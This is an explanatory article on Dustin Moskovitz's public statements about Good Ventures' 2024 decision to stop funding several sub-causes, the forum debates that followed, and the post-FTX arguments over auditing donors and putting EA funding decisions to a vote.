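# Dustin Moskovitz's public statements on Good Ventures' strategy

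## Good Ventures, its adviser and the 2024 decision to fund fewer areas

Dustin Moskovitz is an American entrepreneur who co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give money away through Good Ventures, a private foundation in San Francisco that they set up in 2011, according to the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*. *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* (2026), an interview with Tuna by Stanford's centre on philanthropy, Stanford PACS, puts the total given through the foundation at more than $5 billion. The money pays for malaria control, scientific research, farm animal welfare, protection against pandemics and work on the risks of advanced AI. For years Good Ventures has been the largest donor to AI safety and to the causes of effective altruism.

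Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good. Moskovitz commented under his own name on its main public discussion site, the EA Forum. The rationality community, which overlaps with EA and with AI safety, grew up around the website LessWrong and in the San Francisco Bay Area. Moskovitz has explained much of his foundation's strategy to these two communities in comment threads, often to people whose organisations his money had supported.

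Good Ventures does not do its own research. Tuna told Stanford PACS that when she and Moskovitz started giving, most people advised them to focus on their passions, which "didn't get us very far". Instead of hiring foundation staff, the couple set up a project with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to study causes and recommend grants. That project became Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Tuna and Moskovitz always intended it to serve other donors too, but in its early years it worked mostly for the couple.

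### How a grant reaches Good Ventures

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how the adviser currently recommends grants. A staff member finds a possible grantee and, in many cases, writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator usually spends one to three months on the case, which takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time. The investigator then sends a fuller write-up to a manager and to senior leadership, who give or refuse conditional approval. If they approve, the adviser formally recommends the grant to the body that will pay for it. When that body is Good Ventures, it carries out legal checks and makes the final decision.

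That last step almost never stops a grant. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been paid, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. A donor who wants different grants therefore gains little from the final vote and has to tell the staff much earlier, when they choose what to look into.

Tuna and Moskovitz have had ways to make that happen. According to its 2016 account of its process, Open Philanthropy required a grant to be signed by both Tuna, as president, and Holden Karnofsky, then executive director. A 2017 update turned this into a "50/40/10 rule". For at least half of a program officer's grantmaking, Tuna and Karnofsky had to understand the case and support it. For up to 40% more, they only had to be able to easily imagine supporting the grant if they knew more about it. The last 10% needed only basic checks. Open Philanthropy hoped that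 as trust grew, the two would need to do little more than spot-check occasional claims. With the 2024 decision, the donors instead took back some of the judgment that had been delegated.

Most of the adviser's staff work for one of two legal entities, and Tuna chairs the board of each, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. Moskovitz and Alexander Berger, the adviser's chief executive, sit on both boards.

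Good Ventures has described itself as having no full-time staff and relying on Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. A foundation with its own staff can hire more people when it has too much to do, but the leaders whose time and energy ran short at Good Ventures in 2024 were presumably mostly Tuna and Moskovitz themselves.

### The announcement of June 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced on its website that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", or lines of work within a larger funding area. Insect welfare, for example, is a sub-cause of farm animal welfare. The sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and no whole programme would close. By default, it would not add new causes in the near term. The foundation had already told the affected grantees. It apologised to them and wrote that the decision did not reflect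 the value of their work.

Good Ventures wrote that it had failed to allow for the time its leaders needed to engage with each new cause, and that it now wanted fewer strategies, ones in which they felt "more bought in". It did not cite a lack of money. It had been expanding quickly towards a "spend-down" rate of giving, a pace that uses up a fortune instead of preserving it, and it still planned to increase its grants in most existing areas. Moskovitz gave a fuller explanation in the forum discussion that followed, stressing responsibility and non-monetary burdens.

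Good Ventures also made clear that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*, confirmed this on the EA Forum on 14 June and apologised for Open Philanthropy's part in not seeing the change coming. He warned that his staff would now apply a higher bar to any grant that might draw on Good Ventures' limited attention. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, pressed him on how much this mattered. Habryka was confident that staff, if surveyed, would report being unable to make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants, and he called the change huge. Berger accepted "non-trivial" but replied that "huge" was a judgment call.

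The notice gave percentages but no dollar figures, which can be roughly estimated from the foundation's own accounts. In 2023 Good Ventures funded $575 million in grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended, including $155 million for charities and projects that GiveWell had selected. Five per cent of $575 million is about $29 million. If 2023 is a fair base year, the exits were worth at most that much a year, and possibly much less, since the notice put them at "less than 5%".

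A grant that was a small share of Good Ventures' budget could still be much of a grantee's income. Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds and conducts research on wild animal welfare, was receiving about $2 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. That was 7% of the $29 million ceiling and about half of the charity's income.

### Which areas it left

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the areas Good Ventures stopped funding. The list below is pieced together from accounts by people who worked for Open Philanthropy or depended on its grants. Several of the grantees gave theirs in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, an EA Forum thread from later in 2024.

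| Area | Who reported it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds: possible future AI systems whose own interests might matter morally | Berger | Staff wanted to explore the area; Good Ventures did not plan to fund it |
| Wild animal welfare | Wild Animal Initiative, Rethink Priorities | Good Ventures was ending its support |
| Invertebrate welfare, including farmed shrimp and insects | Rethink Priorities, Shrimp Welfare Project, Arthropoda Foundation | Grants would end, leaving gaps for other funders |
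| Rationality community building | Habryka | Lightcone and several related programmes could expect no more grants |
| Some right-of-center AI policy advocacy | Luke Muehlhauser, Habryka | Good Ventures did not see itself as the right funder |
| Human genetic engineering and reproductive technology | Habryka | Closed to funding |

The kind of evidence behind these entries varies. Berger spoke for the adviser, and the animal charities described their own grants. Habryka relied partly on an email from Open Philanthropy about his own case and partly on what staff and other grantees had told him. The entry on genetic engineering rests on little besides his word and a similar remark from another forum commenter. Moskovitz himself supported Habryka's account of the rationality community, writing that he no longer wanted "to be responsible for that community".

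Berger described digital minds as a potential new focus area, so strictly speaking Good Ventures declined to enter it rather than leaving it. According to a reply in the same thread, the farm animal welfare budget would stay the same, with funds moving to other work within it.

In late 2024, Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, said Good Ventures had told his team that it was not the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-center advocacy on AI. He described the boundaries as fuzzy and liable to change, but rejected the claim that the foundation avoided anything even slightly right of center. It funded many groups that dealt regularly with Republicans, and his team took other right-of-center proposals to other donors. In his experience, good proposals were scarcer than money. Habryka disagreed. He thought Open Philanthropy's own earlier choices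 had kept it from meeting most of the people who could do such work. Neither published figures that would settle the disagreement.

Habryka's larger complaint was that "reducing the number of core priority areas" was the wrong description of the exits, and that Good Ventures had in effect blacklisted certain methods, associations and conclusions. Lightcone could not get a grant even though it works on AI safety, which remained a priority. He wrote that staff had confirmed to him that an organisation active in one of the closed areas might lose support for everything else it did, with occasional exceptions where that activity was a small part of its work. Moskovitz did not deny the breadth, and replied that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". If Habryka's account is right, the decision had a wider effect than the 5% figure indicates, because that figure includes only the money withdrawn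 and not the projects that organisations avoided for fear of losing their other grants.

Leaf, a programme for school students, may not belong on the list. It said in the forum thread that it was short of funds partly because Open Philanthropy had a policy of no longer making community-building grants aimed at high-school students and other minors. That policy may have been unrelated to the June announcement.

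### What happened to the grantees

The funding ended gradually. In July 2024 Good Ventures gave $200,000 to New York University's programme on wild animals, and Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* records it as an "exit grant". Wild Animal Initiative kept the $6 million it was already due to receive for the three years to June 2026.

A newer foundation, the Navigation Fund, then took over a good part of the animal work. It made a non-binding commitment to support the affected recurring grantees of Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme until the end of 2026. Because the old grants ended on different dates, the length of the extra support varied. It meant six more months at the old level, or about $1 million, for Wild Animal Initiative, and about a year for Shrimp Welfare Project, which had relied on Open Philanthropy for 80–90% of its funding.

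Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, said in the forum thread that grants in the two closed animal areas had supported much of its work over the previous 18 months, including its publications on shrimp and farmed insects. The Navigation Fund had agreed to support its insect work through 2026, but its other invertebrate projects and its wild animal projects had no secure funding. Wild Animal Initiative, however, reported that Rethink Priorities had not been receiving Open Philanthropy money for its wild animal programme. Rethink Priorities also thought it had lost significant funding for research on digital sentience, though its representative called that estimate speculative. It had raised some replacement money for this research but had no long-term commitments.

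Scientists who study insect sentience had a harder time replacing Good Ventures' funding. The Arthropoda Foundation, which formed to coordinate and help fund their work, had not yet replaced all of it.

*Wild Animal Initiative 2024 review and 2025 plans* kept the charity's target budget at $3.78 million and most of its activities intact, but cut funding for outside researchers from $2 million to $670,000, citing uncertainty after Open Philanthropy's exit. The cut fell largely on university scientists who had never received grants directly from Good Ventures. The charity also had to plan for losing another funder, because the Navigation Fund, which had stepped in after Open Philanthropy left, planned to decide late in 2026 whether to continue its support.

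### The partial reopening of October 2025

On 1 October 2025 Berger added an update under his original post, saying that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of proposals in right-of-center AI policy and in a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy, the study of humanity's long-run prospects. He did not mention wild animals, invertebrates or the rationality community.

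He did not think it "a huge update", because by then the adviser could take such proposals to other donors. Coefficient Giving has since told applicants for AI governance money that their funding might come from Good Ventures or any of more than 20 other philanthropists. Digital minds research, the area that Good Ventures reopened most clearly, had also found other backers, so Good Ventures no longer had to be its main funder. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (2025) announced fellowships and project grants from Longview Philanthropy, working with the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* invited another round of applications, which closed in July 2026.

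Good Ventures does not appear to have announced any further reopening in 2026, although its giving grew fast. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. He described the foundation as "eager to accelerate" its giving. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced one of the largest commitments since then, Coefficient Giving's pledge to GiveWell, a long-standing partner, for global health. This fits the original explanation reasonably well, because a foundation short of attention can give far more money to causes it already knows while staying out of small, unfamiliar ones.

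### The state of the record

Most of what Moskovitz wrote about the exits is in the comments under Berger's 2024 post, but his comments are now hard to identify. By May 2025 the forum attributed them to "[anonymous]". Some copies on a mirror site omit all commenters' names, so nothing separates his remarks from those of the people he was answering.

A copy of Moskovitz's forum profile helps identify which of the unsigned comments in the thread are his. It gives his total as 65 comments and shows the latest under his name, with wording that matches some of the unsigned ones. These include his remarks on insect welfare, on the norms of the rationality community and on wanting a say over his own grants. Other comments can be attributed to him only from context, because the writer answers as the person whose money it is.

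Habryka guessed that public reputation, or a more general downside of funding "weird" things, mattered a lot to the donors. Moskovitz first called this "basically right", then added a note taking that back because readers had misunderstood what he meant to affirm. The original wording is still visible next to the note, and it is easy to quote one without the other. Later in the thread, he complained that people kept reducing his reasons to "PR risk" and asked them to stop paraphrasing him and use "actual quotes".

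## Why Moskovitz stopped funding work he could not stand behind

Good Ventures explained its exits by writing that working in so many areas had "stretched us too thin". Moskovitz gave a longer argument in his forum comments of June 2024, with two parts that readers often conflated. He argued that every area a donor supports takes something from the donor besides money, and he no longer wanted to give that to work he only half believed in. He also felt responsible for what his grantees did with his money, whether or not anybody blamed him for it.

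### What a grant costs besides money

Moskovitz listed the non-monetary inputs to giving as "energy, attention, stress, political influence" and called them "more finite than capital". While Good Ventures was expanding, its money felt almost unlimited, and "we assumed all the other inputs were ~infinite too", he wrote.

Nearly every cause area took some of Moskovitz's energy, even with an adviser doing the research. His energy was limited, and he found it harder to give to areas where he lacked conviction. He had not foreseen that this problem would tend to be worse in each new area Good Ventures added. He deferred for a long time, "until it became too much". When he finally cut funding, he looked for areas that combined "low conviction + highest pain potential".

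Moskovitz gave national politics as an example of a burden he bore with conviction, and insect welfare as one he bore without it. His and Tuna's political work made him anxious about retribution. He called it a "stressful side hustle", had hoped it would not recur, and doubted that it even counted as effective altruism, but he did it anyway. His concern about insect welfare was that the same effort could go to chickens, cows or pigs, and he mentioned no threat or scandal. He had thought about the question for a long time and believed he could be convinced, but nobody had convinced him yet. The sums were small but growing, and farm animal welfare contained more and more small areas like it. He preferred that someone who felt strongly about insects "take the wheel".

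The political work was probably the more stressful of the two, so stress alone did not determine which work he stopped funding. The insect example is a little odd because spending money that could have helped chickens is an ordinary monetary cost. Moskovitz presumably meant that doubts about where the money should go kept taking up his attention.

Habryka guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He thought the donors did not consider the closed areas valuable and Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. Another commenter asked why research on digital minds should take more of the donors' attention than technical grants in AI safety. Moskovitz replied to Habryka that he generally believed all the areas were valuable, "in expectation anyway", meaning on average across the ways they might turn out. On his account, limited capacity and lack of conviction are hard to separate, because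 lack of conviction is what makes an area tiring. Habryka was right that belief in the work mattered, but the notice had not hidden this. Moskovitz already felt "more than fully occupied with AI Safety" and thought it deserved more of his attention, so he had reason to stop funding digital minds research even if it was not unusually demanding.

Habryka also doubted that a donor has to bear these burdens. He argued that people tolerate billionaires who spend fortunes on yachts without explaining themselves, so Moskovitz could give to whatever he thought was good. Habryka expected this to earn more respect and political capital than funding only what Moskovitz could publicly defend. But a yacht buyer doesn't have to answer for what grantees do later, which was much of what troubled Moskovitz.

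### Responsibility for what grantees do

Moskovitz wrote that everyone else had framed the debate around reputation, while he cared about where he believed his responsibility lay. He wanted "agency over our grants". He did not want to see somebody he loathed on a public platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform".

Moskovitz accepted that acting on this would sometimes do less good. Good Ventures had already conceded that it was very likely leaving "significant opportunities for impact on the table". Moskovitz went further and wrote that he no longer wanted responsibility for the rationality community even if supporting it had "positive EV" (expected value), meaning that it would do more good than harm on average. This is a striking position for the largest donor to a movement that relies heavily on expected value. One commenter suggested that he was acting as a virtue ethicist,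 for whom answering for one's actions matters in itself, and not as a utilitarian, who looks only at results. Moskovitz did not adopt the label, and replied that whether he endorsed the work explained some of the decision but not all of it.

A commenter proposed that Good Ventures give a large, one-time endowment to an independent regranter, which would then choose its own grants. If the regranter funded something strange, Good Ventures could answer that it had no control over the grant. Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing, but his team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept that answer, and he came to agree. He wrote that, in the eyes of the world, the original donor remains responsible for every grant downstream.

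Moskovitz cited San Francisco as evidence, saying people there largely reviled the couple for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin or in the later recall election. The only link was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. A statement from the couple's side explaining this helped a little but did not change the story people told.

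The Boudin case is good evidence about blame but weaker evidence about responsibility, because Moskovitz plainly did not think he had backed Boudin in any sense that mattered. Leaving a few areas would make a repeat less likely but would not prevent one, since a grantee in any remaining area could endorse a politician years later. His remark about the platform, by contrast, does not depend on public anger, because he would have known where the money came from even if nobody had ever traced it.

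Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect Good Ventures' name, and he thought that adding layers between a donor and a grant to hide the association damages trust. He still liked the proposal because it would create a separate source of funding. Moskovitz was sympathetic and said he might return to the idea in some years if a real variety of donors proved impossible.

The two men disagreed more deeply about whether donors are responsible for what they don't fund. Moskovitz complained that people blamed him "even for the things we don't do". Habryka held that declining to fund something is also an act with consequences. He objected to spending millions on the growth of EA and AI safety while neglecting the institutions that let those communities argue and coordinate, and compared this to a manager who hires too fast and ignores the company's culture. He added that a discussion platform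 that works properly nearly always hosts people its creators find despicable. If he is right, a donor who leaves an area exchanges one kind of responsibility for another. Moskovitz did not try to refute the argument, but answered that he had long assumed he would not live up to Habryka's values and was "only trying to get back into integrity with my own".

### Decoupling and the Manifest conference

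Much of the argument about platforms was about decoupling, which means judging an idea on its merits, apart from its associations or its holder's other views. Habryka had written that a serious intellectual community must let people follow arguments to conclusions that others shun. Moskovitz agreed with the principle but not with how the rationality community practised it. Over time it had come to seem to him like "a kind of purity test", in which the community welcomed people with the most fringe opinions as long as they held at least one view that was both true and contrarian. He thought the community should look for funders who sincerely shared its approach.

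Habryka called this a poor description. He wrote that rationalists do not dismiss someone on one topic because of that person's shunned opinions on another, but that this is far from welcoming everyone, and that the community is very selective about whom it respects. Nathan Young, another commenter, thought LessWrong was about as edgy as the EA Forum, and that neither was very edgy. He wondered whether Moskovitz had in mind Manifest 2024, a festival in Berkeley about prediction markets, on which people bet on future events. If so, Young thought it unfair to blame the rationalists for it.

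Moskovitz replied that rationalists were "the force that actively makes room for it", even in spaces that belonged to others, and cited a forum post from the previous week as a stark example. He did not name the post, but it was probably *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024), in which one of the festival's organisers defended its guest list after a critical article in The Guardian.

That defence is a clear case of decoupling. The organiser had personally invited about 40 of some 60 special guests, including Richard Hanania, a political writer whose audience was largely right-leaning and whose remarks on race had offended many people. The organiser found some of Hanania's posts on Twitter "quite distasteful" but valued his public support for prediction markets. The organiser cared more that a speaker had something to add than that they had "no skeletons in their closet", and also pointed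 out that most sessions and guests were not controversial.

People who commented on the post described how this policy affected them. A Black attendee had almost stayed away because of Hanania, and at the festival walked past a conversation in which someone asked him why minorities "perform so poorly in so many domains". The attendee found many of the edgier guests very friendly and preferred cultures that allow such arguments, but did not fault people who felt otherwise. A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank stayed away because of the speakers, though he would normally have been keen to come. Others defended the invitation. One wrote that Hanania often told his right-leaning readers when their views didn't match reality, and had argued against factory farming. The forecaster's absence, at least, supports Moskovitz's suspicion that making room for some people drives others out.

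It is less clear that the rationality community was to blame. The organiser said Manifest was "mostly not" an EA event and guessed that 15–25% of attendees identified with EA, though the core team was "proudly EA". *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, a critical account by an attendee, describes an event with few effective altruists and a "very rationalist-coded" atmosphere. That is closer to Moskovitz's view than to Young's.

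Ticket sales and corporate sponsors funded the festival, and no EA funder had sponsored it. Its connection to Good Ventures was the venue, Lighthaven, which belongs to Lightcone, a former recipient of grants recommended by Open Philanthropy. Manifest was therefore at most an indirect example of a platform Moskovitz had paid for. It also probably came too late to cause the exits, because Good Ventures had already told the affected grantees by the time Berger posted the news. Still, it illustrates the kind of thing Moskovitz wanted no part in. He wrote that he could not choose the movement's norms, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

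### Why he excluded whole areas

Habryka wrote that he wanted Good Ventures to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, which both men cared about, not to give him a free hand with the money. He suggested that Open Philanthropy could make that judgment, or Moskovitz could if he had the time. If the rationality community had the faults Moskovitz saw in it, Habryka argued, they would show up as a lack of impact. He thought blacklisting a whole community over a disagreement about how it should work was extreme, and rare even among philanthropists outside EA.

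Moskovitz replied that whether he had the time was "precisely the problem". He could not know everyone in the community, and he had disagreed with the outcomes of too many grants to trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough. Good Ventures had first tried to be selective and "take a scalpel to the problem", but he could not connect his first impressions of a grant with its later results well enough to rely on them. Because he could not reliably identify the grants he would regret, he stopped funding the categories they came from.

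This is a coherent reason to rule out whole categories of grants, but outsiders cannot check it because Moskovitz did not say which grants had gone wrong or how often. Without those details, it is hard to know whether better information would have made the selective approach work. He accepted that the rule would also exclude grants he would have been glad to make.

Habryka also worried that people would start avoiding anything near the closed areas. Moskovitz took his word for it and conceded that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He had not intended it and promised to try to reduce it. In a later podcast episode, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Habryka described how the effect might work. He said Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project's risk to the donors' reputation had to be obviously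 low. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response.

Moskovitz and Habryka also argued over the word "blacklist". Moskovitz took it as an accusation that Good Ventures had lied when it described the change as a reduction in the number of areas it funded. Habryka denied meaning that and thanked him for being candid about the broad outline, but still thought the original announcement should have been clearer. That criticism was reasonable, since nothing in the announcement suggested that the community a grantee served could count against it.

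### The argument over "PR risk"

Moskovitz called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame" for his decision. The confusion began with his reply to Habryka, which he later retracted. Most readers focused on reputation, but Moskovitz explained that he had read Habryka's remark about "weird" grants as also covering other kinds of downsides, and had been pleased to see it.

In a passage he later retracted, Moskovitz wrote that research on digital minds makes people think AI safety is about "Terminator scenarios", in which machine consciousness sets off the catastrophe, and that this burdens the whole movement as well as him and Tuna. In a separate comment, which he did not retract, he wrote that he had not meant to argue against the research and considered digital minds "within the circle of moral concern". He hoped for another funder with time for both the research and the work of explaining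 it.

People began arguing about the example before the retraction was clear to everyone. Habryka doubted that such research would do much harm to anyone's reputation, and thought a movement had "lost its path" if it never asked whether the minds it wants to control have moral value. Another commenter believed a hostile journalist could easily make the research look bad, and had found that even highly educated friends thought it a strange use of money.

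Another objection was that Good Ventures seemed to be cutting the wrong things. One commenter observed that almost all the bad press of the previous year had concerned AI risk, FTX or billionaire philanthropy, while the closed areas had attracted very little. Moskovitz agreed that plenty of negative attention would continue and said he came from the "less is less" school of PR. This is a weak defence of cutting areas to protect a reputation, because it does not explain why he kept AI safety, one of the biggest targets. The choice makes more sense if his convictions also mattered, since he was willing to put up with a lot of criticism over AI safety but not much over insects.

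Habryka argued that the cuts would also deprive the movement of good publicity. He thought a willingness to fund unusual questions, from decision theory to wild animal suffering, had helped attract other wealthy technology founders, including Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Moskovitz found it "pretty counterintuitive" that these three would otherwise have stayed away, and thought a different approach might have built a much larger coalition. He also suggested that his own withdrawal was evidence of how these ideas strike people whose support the community might want, and Habryka agreed that he should update somewhat on it. Neither quoted the three donors on their motives, and Moskovitz admitted he had no good way to settle the question.

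Another commenter gave a more concrete example from animal welfare. They considered stunning shrimp before slaughter one of the most cost-effective projects available, and said it could get funding only because effective altruists had been willing to explore strange ideas. By contrast, other animal groups were already campaigning to improve the lives of chickens before EA money arrived. This is a reason to think the areas Moskovitz stopped funding were valuable, which he had not denied, but it does not show that he was the right person to fund them.

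Reputation played a part. Moskovitz wrote that he could not escape responsibility for his grantees, "reputationally or otherwise". In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Habryka says Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024 and so restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. But this account omits reasons that don't depend on what outsiders think of Moskovitz, such as his doubts about insect welfare and his discomfort at paying for a platform.

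### Choosing to be "less legible"

Several people in the thread asked for a list of the closed areas and the reasons for each. Moskovitz declined, for much the same reasons he had given for narrowing his grants. He wrote that any further detail would become "additional attack surface area", and that the attitude in EA communities was "give an inch, fight a mile", so he would choose to be "less legible instead".

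Moskovitz clarified that he meant attacks from effective altruists, not from the hostile outsiders some readers thought he feared. These effective altruists wanted to debate where every boundary lay, both in the comments and in private messages to him. He wrote that Good Ventures had not communicated more thoroughly on the forum because of its past experience communicating there.

His reticence fits his concern about how much attention grantmaking takes, since explaining a decision draws on the same attention as making it. But it made it harder for other donors to take over the work he had dropped, as he hoped they would. As one commenter pointed out, Berger's post named only digital minds, so a donor could not learn from it that work on wild animals or invertebrates needed money. Another warned that when a funder explains less, people's confusion builds up and then comes out all at once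 when they have somewhere to express it.

The thread had 143 comments. Moskovitz wrote that speaking up had been a mistake and that he would stop, then retracted this and apologised for his frustration. By the time *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* came out in April 2025, he had deleted his forum account.

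## Effective altruism after FTX: other donors and control of the money

Moskovitz wanted to be responsible for fewer grants, and for a while another donor seemed able to fund the rest. Sam Bankman-Fried, an EA donor, owned the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and *EA and the current funding situation* (2022) put his net worth at an estimated $24 billion, nearly all of which he intended to give away. Two years earlier, Open Philanthropy had potential assets of $14 billion from Moskovitz and Tuna. FTX and its charity, the Future Fund, collapsed in November 2022. Moskovitz was then by far the movement's largest donor, and people on the EA Forum began to ask how safe his money was and who should control it.

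### The proposal to audit Moskovitz

Within weeks a forum user asked whether the community should have an independent investigator check that Moskovitz's fortune was "morally legitimate and stable". The user thought Moskovitz was probably not a fraud and called the check basic housekeeping. The user argued that if Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, turned out to be a fraudster, Moskovitz could take the money elsewhere, but that missing a fraud by Moskovitz himself might be worse.

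Moskovitz replied that everyone knew "in cinematic detail" how he had become wealthy, presumably a reference to the film about Facebook's early years. California's tax authority had recently audited his filings for 2016 to 2018, and he ran a practice audit every year to prepare for real ones. Asana, as a public company, had to publish audited accounts and had done so the day before. He was open to an independent audit but doubted it would add much. He thought it would be more novel to copy politicians, who research their own weak points before an opponent does.

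This answer addresses fraud better than stability, because a tax audit can show that someone reported his income correctly but doesn't protect the value of his shares. One person replied that Asana's shares had just fallen sharply on the news Moskovitz linked to. Another commenter asked whether he would mind people publicly forecasting his net worth, since so much of EA now depended on it.

In February 2024, a commenter on an essay Moskovitz had written about EA and FTX said it left out the community's failure to notice the problem. Moskovitz replied that if another major donor turned up with a more mysterious background than his, "we should totally pressure them to undergo an audit!" But he doubted that the next scandal would look like FTX. He said the real problem had been "the lack of smoking guns", because it is very hard to remove someone from power without one. He cited Elon Musk and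 also Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board had fired and then reinstated a few months earlier. He predicted that the movement would again fail to catch possible scandals, and said he had written the essay to "soften the ground" so that people would not see the next one as "a fatally damning tragedy".

He is probably right that nobody could have forced Bankman-Fried out on suspicion alone. But EA organisations had to decide how far to rely on Bankman-Fried's donations, and they didn't need proof of wrongdoing to do that. Habryka went further in the June 2024 thread, where he said that different grants from Open Philanthropy might have prevented the FTX disaster, or at least reduced the fallout. He added that the new funding policy did the most harm to the people who had done the most for the movement's reputation afterwards. He named neither the grants nor the people, so it is hard to judge whether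 he was right.

### Who would get to vote

Other critics wanted to take control of the money away from a few donors. Carla Zoe Cremer had proposed that within five years EA should make its funding decisions collectively, starting with small pots of money in a safe cause area. A group writing as ConcernedEAs repeated the proposal in January 2023, and also wanted donors to commit a large share of their wealth to bodies that the movement controlled. *The EA community does not own its donors’ money* (2023) replied to both. It argued that a donor who takes a community's advice on some questions does not owe it a say on all of them, and that Karnofsky and Berger were much better at choosing grants than a group picked by lottery. It also asked who belonged to the "EA community".

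Moskovitz joined the discussion with "a brief word from our sponsors". He had seriously considered Cremer's proposal and admitted that his interest in it was "quite selfish". He told Berger, "I don't like having the responsibility". He largely deferred to Berger but still felt responsible, because deferring was also a decision. Eighteen months later, he tried to reduce that responsibility by funding fewer areas.

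Moskovitz's objection was to the question of membership, which he called "a complete non-starter". He had asked Justin Rosenstein, his Asana co-founder, who had since started a group that favoured sortition, the choice of decision-makers by lot. Rosenstein thought there was effectively no good way to define an electorate unless it was everyone in a particular place or everyone in the world. Moskovitz could not think of a third way that people would be unable to corrupt, for instance by recruiting outsiders to vote as a bloc. Charging members dues did not seem enough protection when they would control large sums. He cited the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, which had nearly suffered a hostile takeover in San Francisco in 2015, "albeit for reasons I support!" The example shows that the danger is real, but since the takeover evidently failed, it does not show that the danger is unmanageable.

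People in EA also disagreed about whether to put the long-term future first and whether to count animals, including shrimp. A vote was supposed to settle these questions, among others, but Moskovitz thought any test of membership would have to answer them first. Separate pools of money for separate worldviews were possible, but he thought they would have to be so narrow that they defeated the point.

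His last worry was that voters would prefer popular causes to neglected ones. He noted that Giving What We Can, which recommends places to donate, gave a top rating to a climate change fund. This was weak evidence because, as others told him, the fund was one of 12 with that rating, and expert evaluators, not voters, chose them. The fund's manager added that it paid for advocacy to improve how the world spends its enormous climate budgets, which might do a lot of good because the cause is not neglected. Moskovitz answered that one could say the same of almost any large cause, such as education or art, and that climate already had many clever funders. He agreed that some climate grants could meet Open Philanthropy's standard.

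Berger raised a different objection, that if fairness requires democracy, it requires giving a say to far more people than a self-selected community. Another commenter said that being an effective altruist gave them no better claim to make decisions about malaria nets than the Kenyans who sleep under the nets. Moskovitz agreed with Berger and doubted that democracy was intrinsically better than other forms of government, but thought it was often the best protection against abuse. He suggested a narrower remedy, an appeals board for complaints about retaliation or conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy would keep the formal power but have strong reasons to defer to the board.

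### Karma and lotteries

Several people tried to solve the membership problem. One suggested letting forum users vote in proportion to their karma, the points they earn when others upvote what they write. This commenter expected the forum to choose worse grants than Open Philanthropy, and proposed a test: users would allocate an imaginary budget every year, and after five years everyone would compare their choices with Open Philanthropy's.

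Others said that a large group of new users could cheat by voting one another up, and that rules against this, such as ignoring recent karma, would also shut out honest newcomers. One commenter guessed that someone pretending to be an effective altruist to collect karma could earn 40 to 60 points an hour. If each point controlled $10 of grants, that person could direct $400 to $600 to their favourite cause for each hour spent.

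Moskovitz said it was "not crazy" to weigh the opinions of high-karma users formally. But he wrote that every safeguard made the system less democratic, "and if you walk all the way along that path you get to institutions", meaning bodies like the one he already funded. A commenter replied that intermediate options were worth exploring. Moskovitz thought EA was already somewhere in between, and preferred to judge specific changes.

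ConcernedEAs defended choosing an assembly by lot from people who had shown some commitment, for example by working at an EA organisation or giving away part of their income. The assembly would discuss broad strategy for a portion of one fund. Since any one person would have only a small chance of selection, they thought it very unlikely that anybody would spend years "deep cover" in the movement to get in. This is a good answer to infiltration, at least while the sums are small, but it does less to resolve disputes over who should be eligible. Another commenter warned that even a small trial could set off fights about whether to exclude right-wing people, or whether Bankman-Fried could vote from prison.

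Moskovitz asked why the group needed his "blessing" if they meant to start small. He said they could raise money from other EA donors, and that Open Philanthropy might support them if their grants looked good. He admitted that his research into the question had been shallow and said he was hoping for interesting suggestions. Two months after FTX's collapse, there were few other large donors to ask, though his challenge was fair in principle.

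### From two large donors back to one

In June 2024 Moskovitz described how FTX had affected his thinking about this. When FTX appeared, "it felt like plurality was happening", and as soon as it was gone he became "quite fixated" on the subject again. When a commenter said it had always been a mistake to regard two big funders as enough, Moskovitz replied that he had never thought two were enough but had seen having two as momentum. "'Tomorrow, there will be more of us' doesn't feel true anymore", he wrote. He had been more hopeful soon after the collapse, when he wrote that recent history made new large funders for work on existential risk more likely. By 2024 he saw the movement "becoming less and less appealing to other funders", and believed this was connected with the strain he felt.

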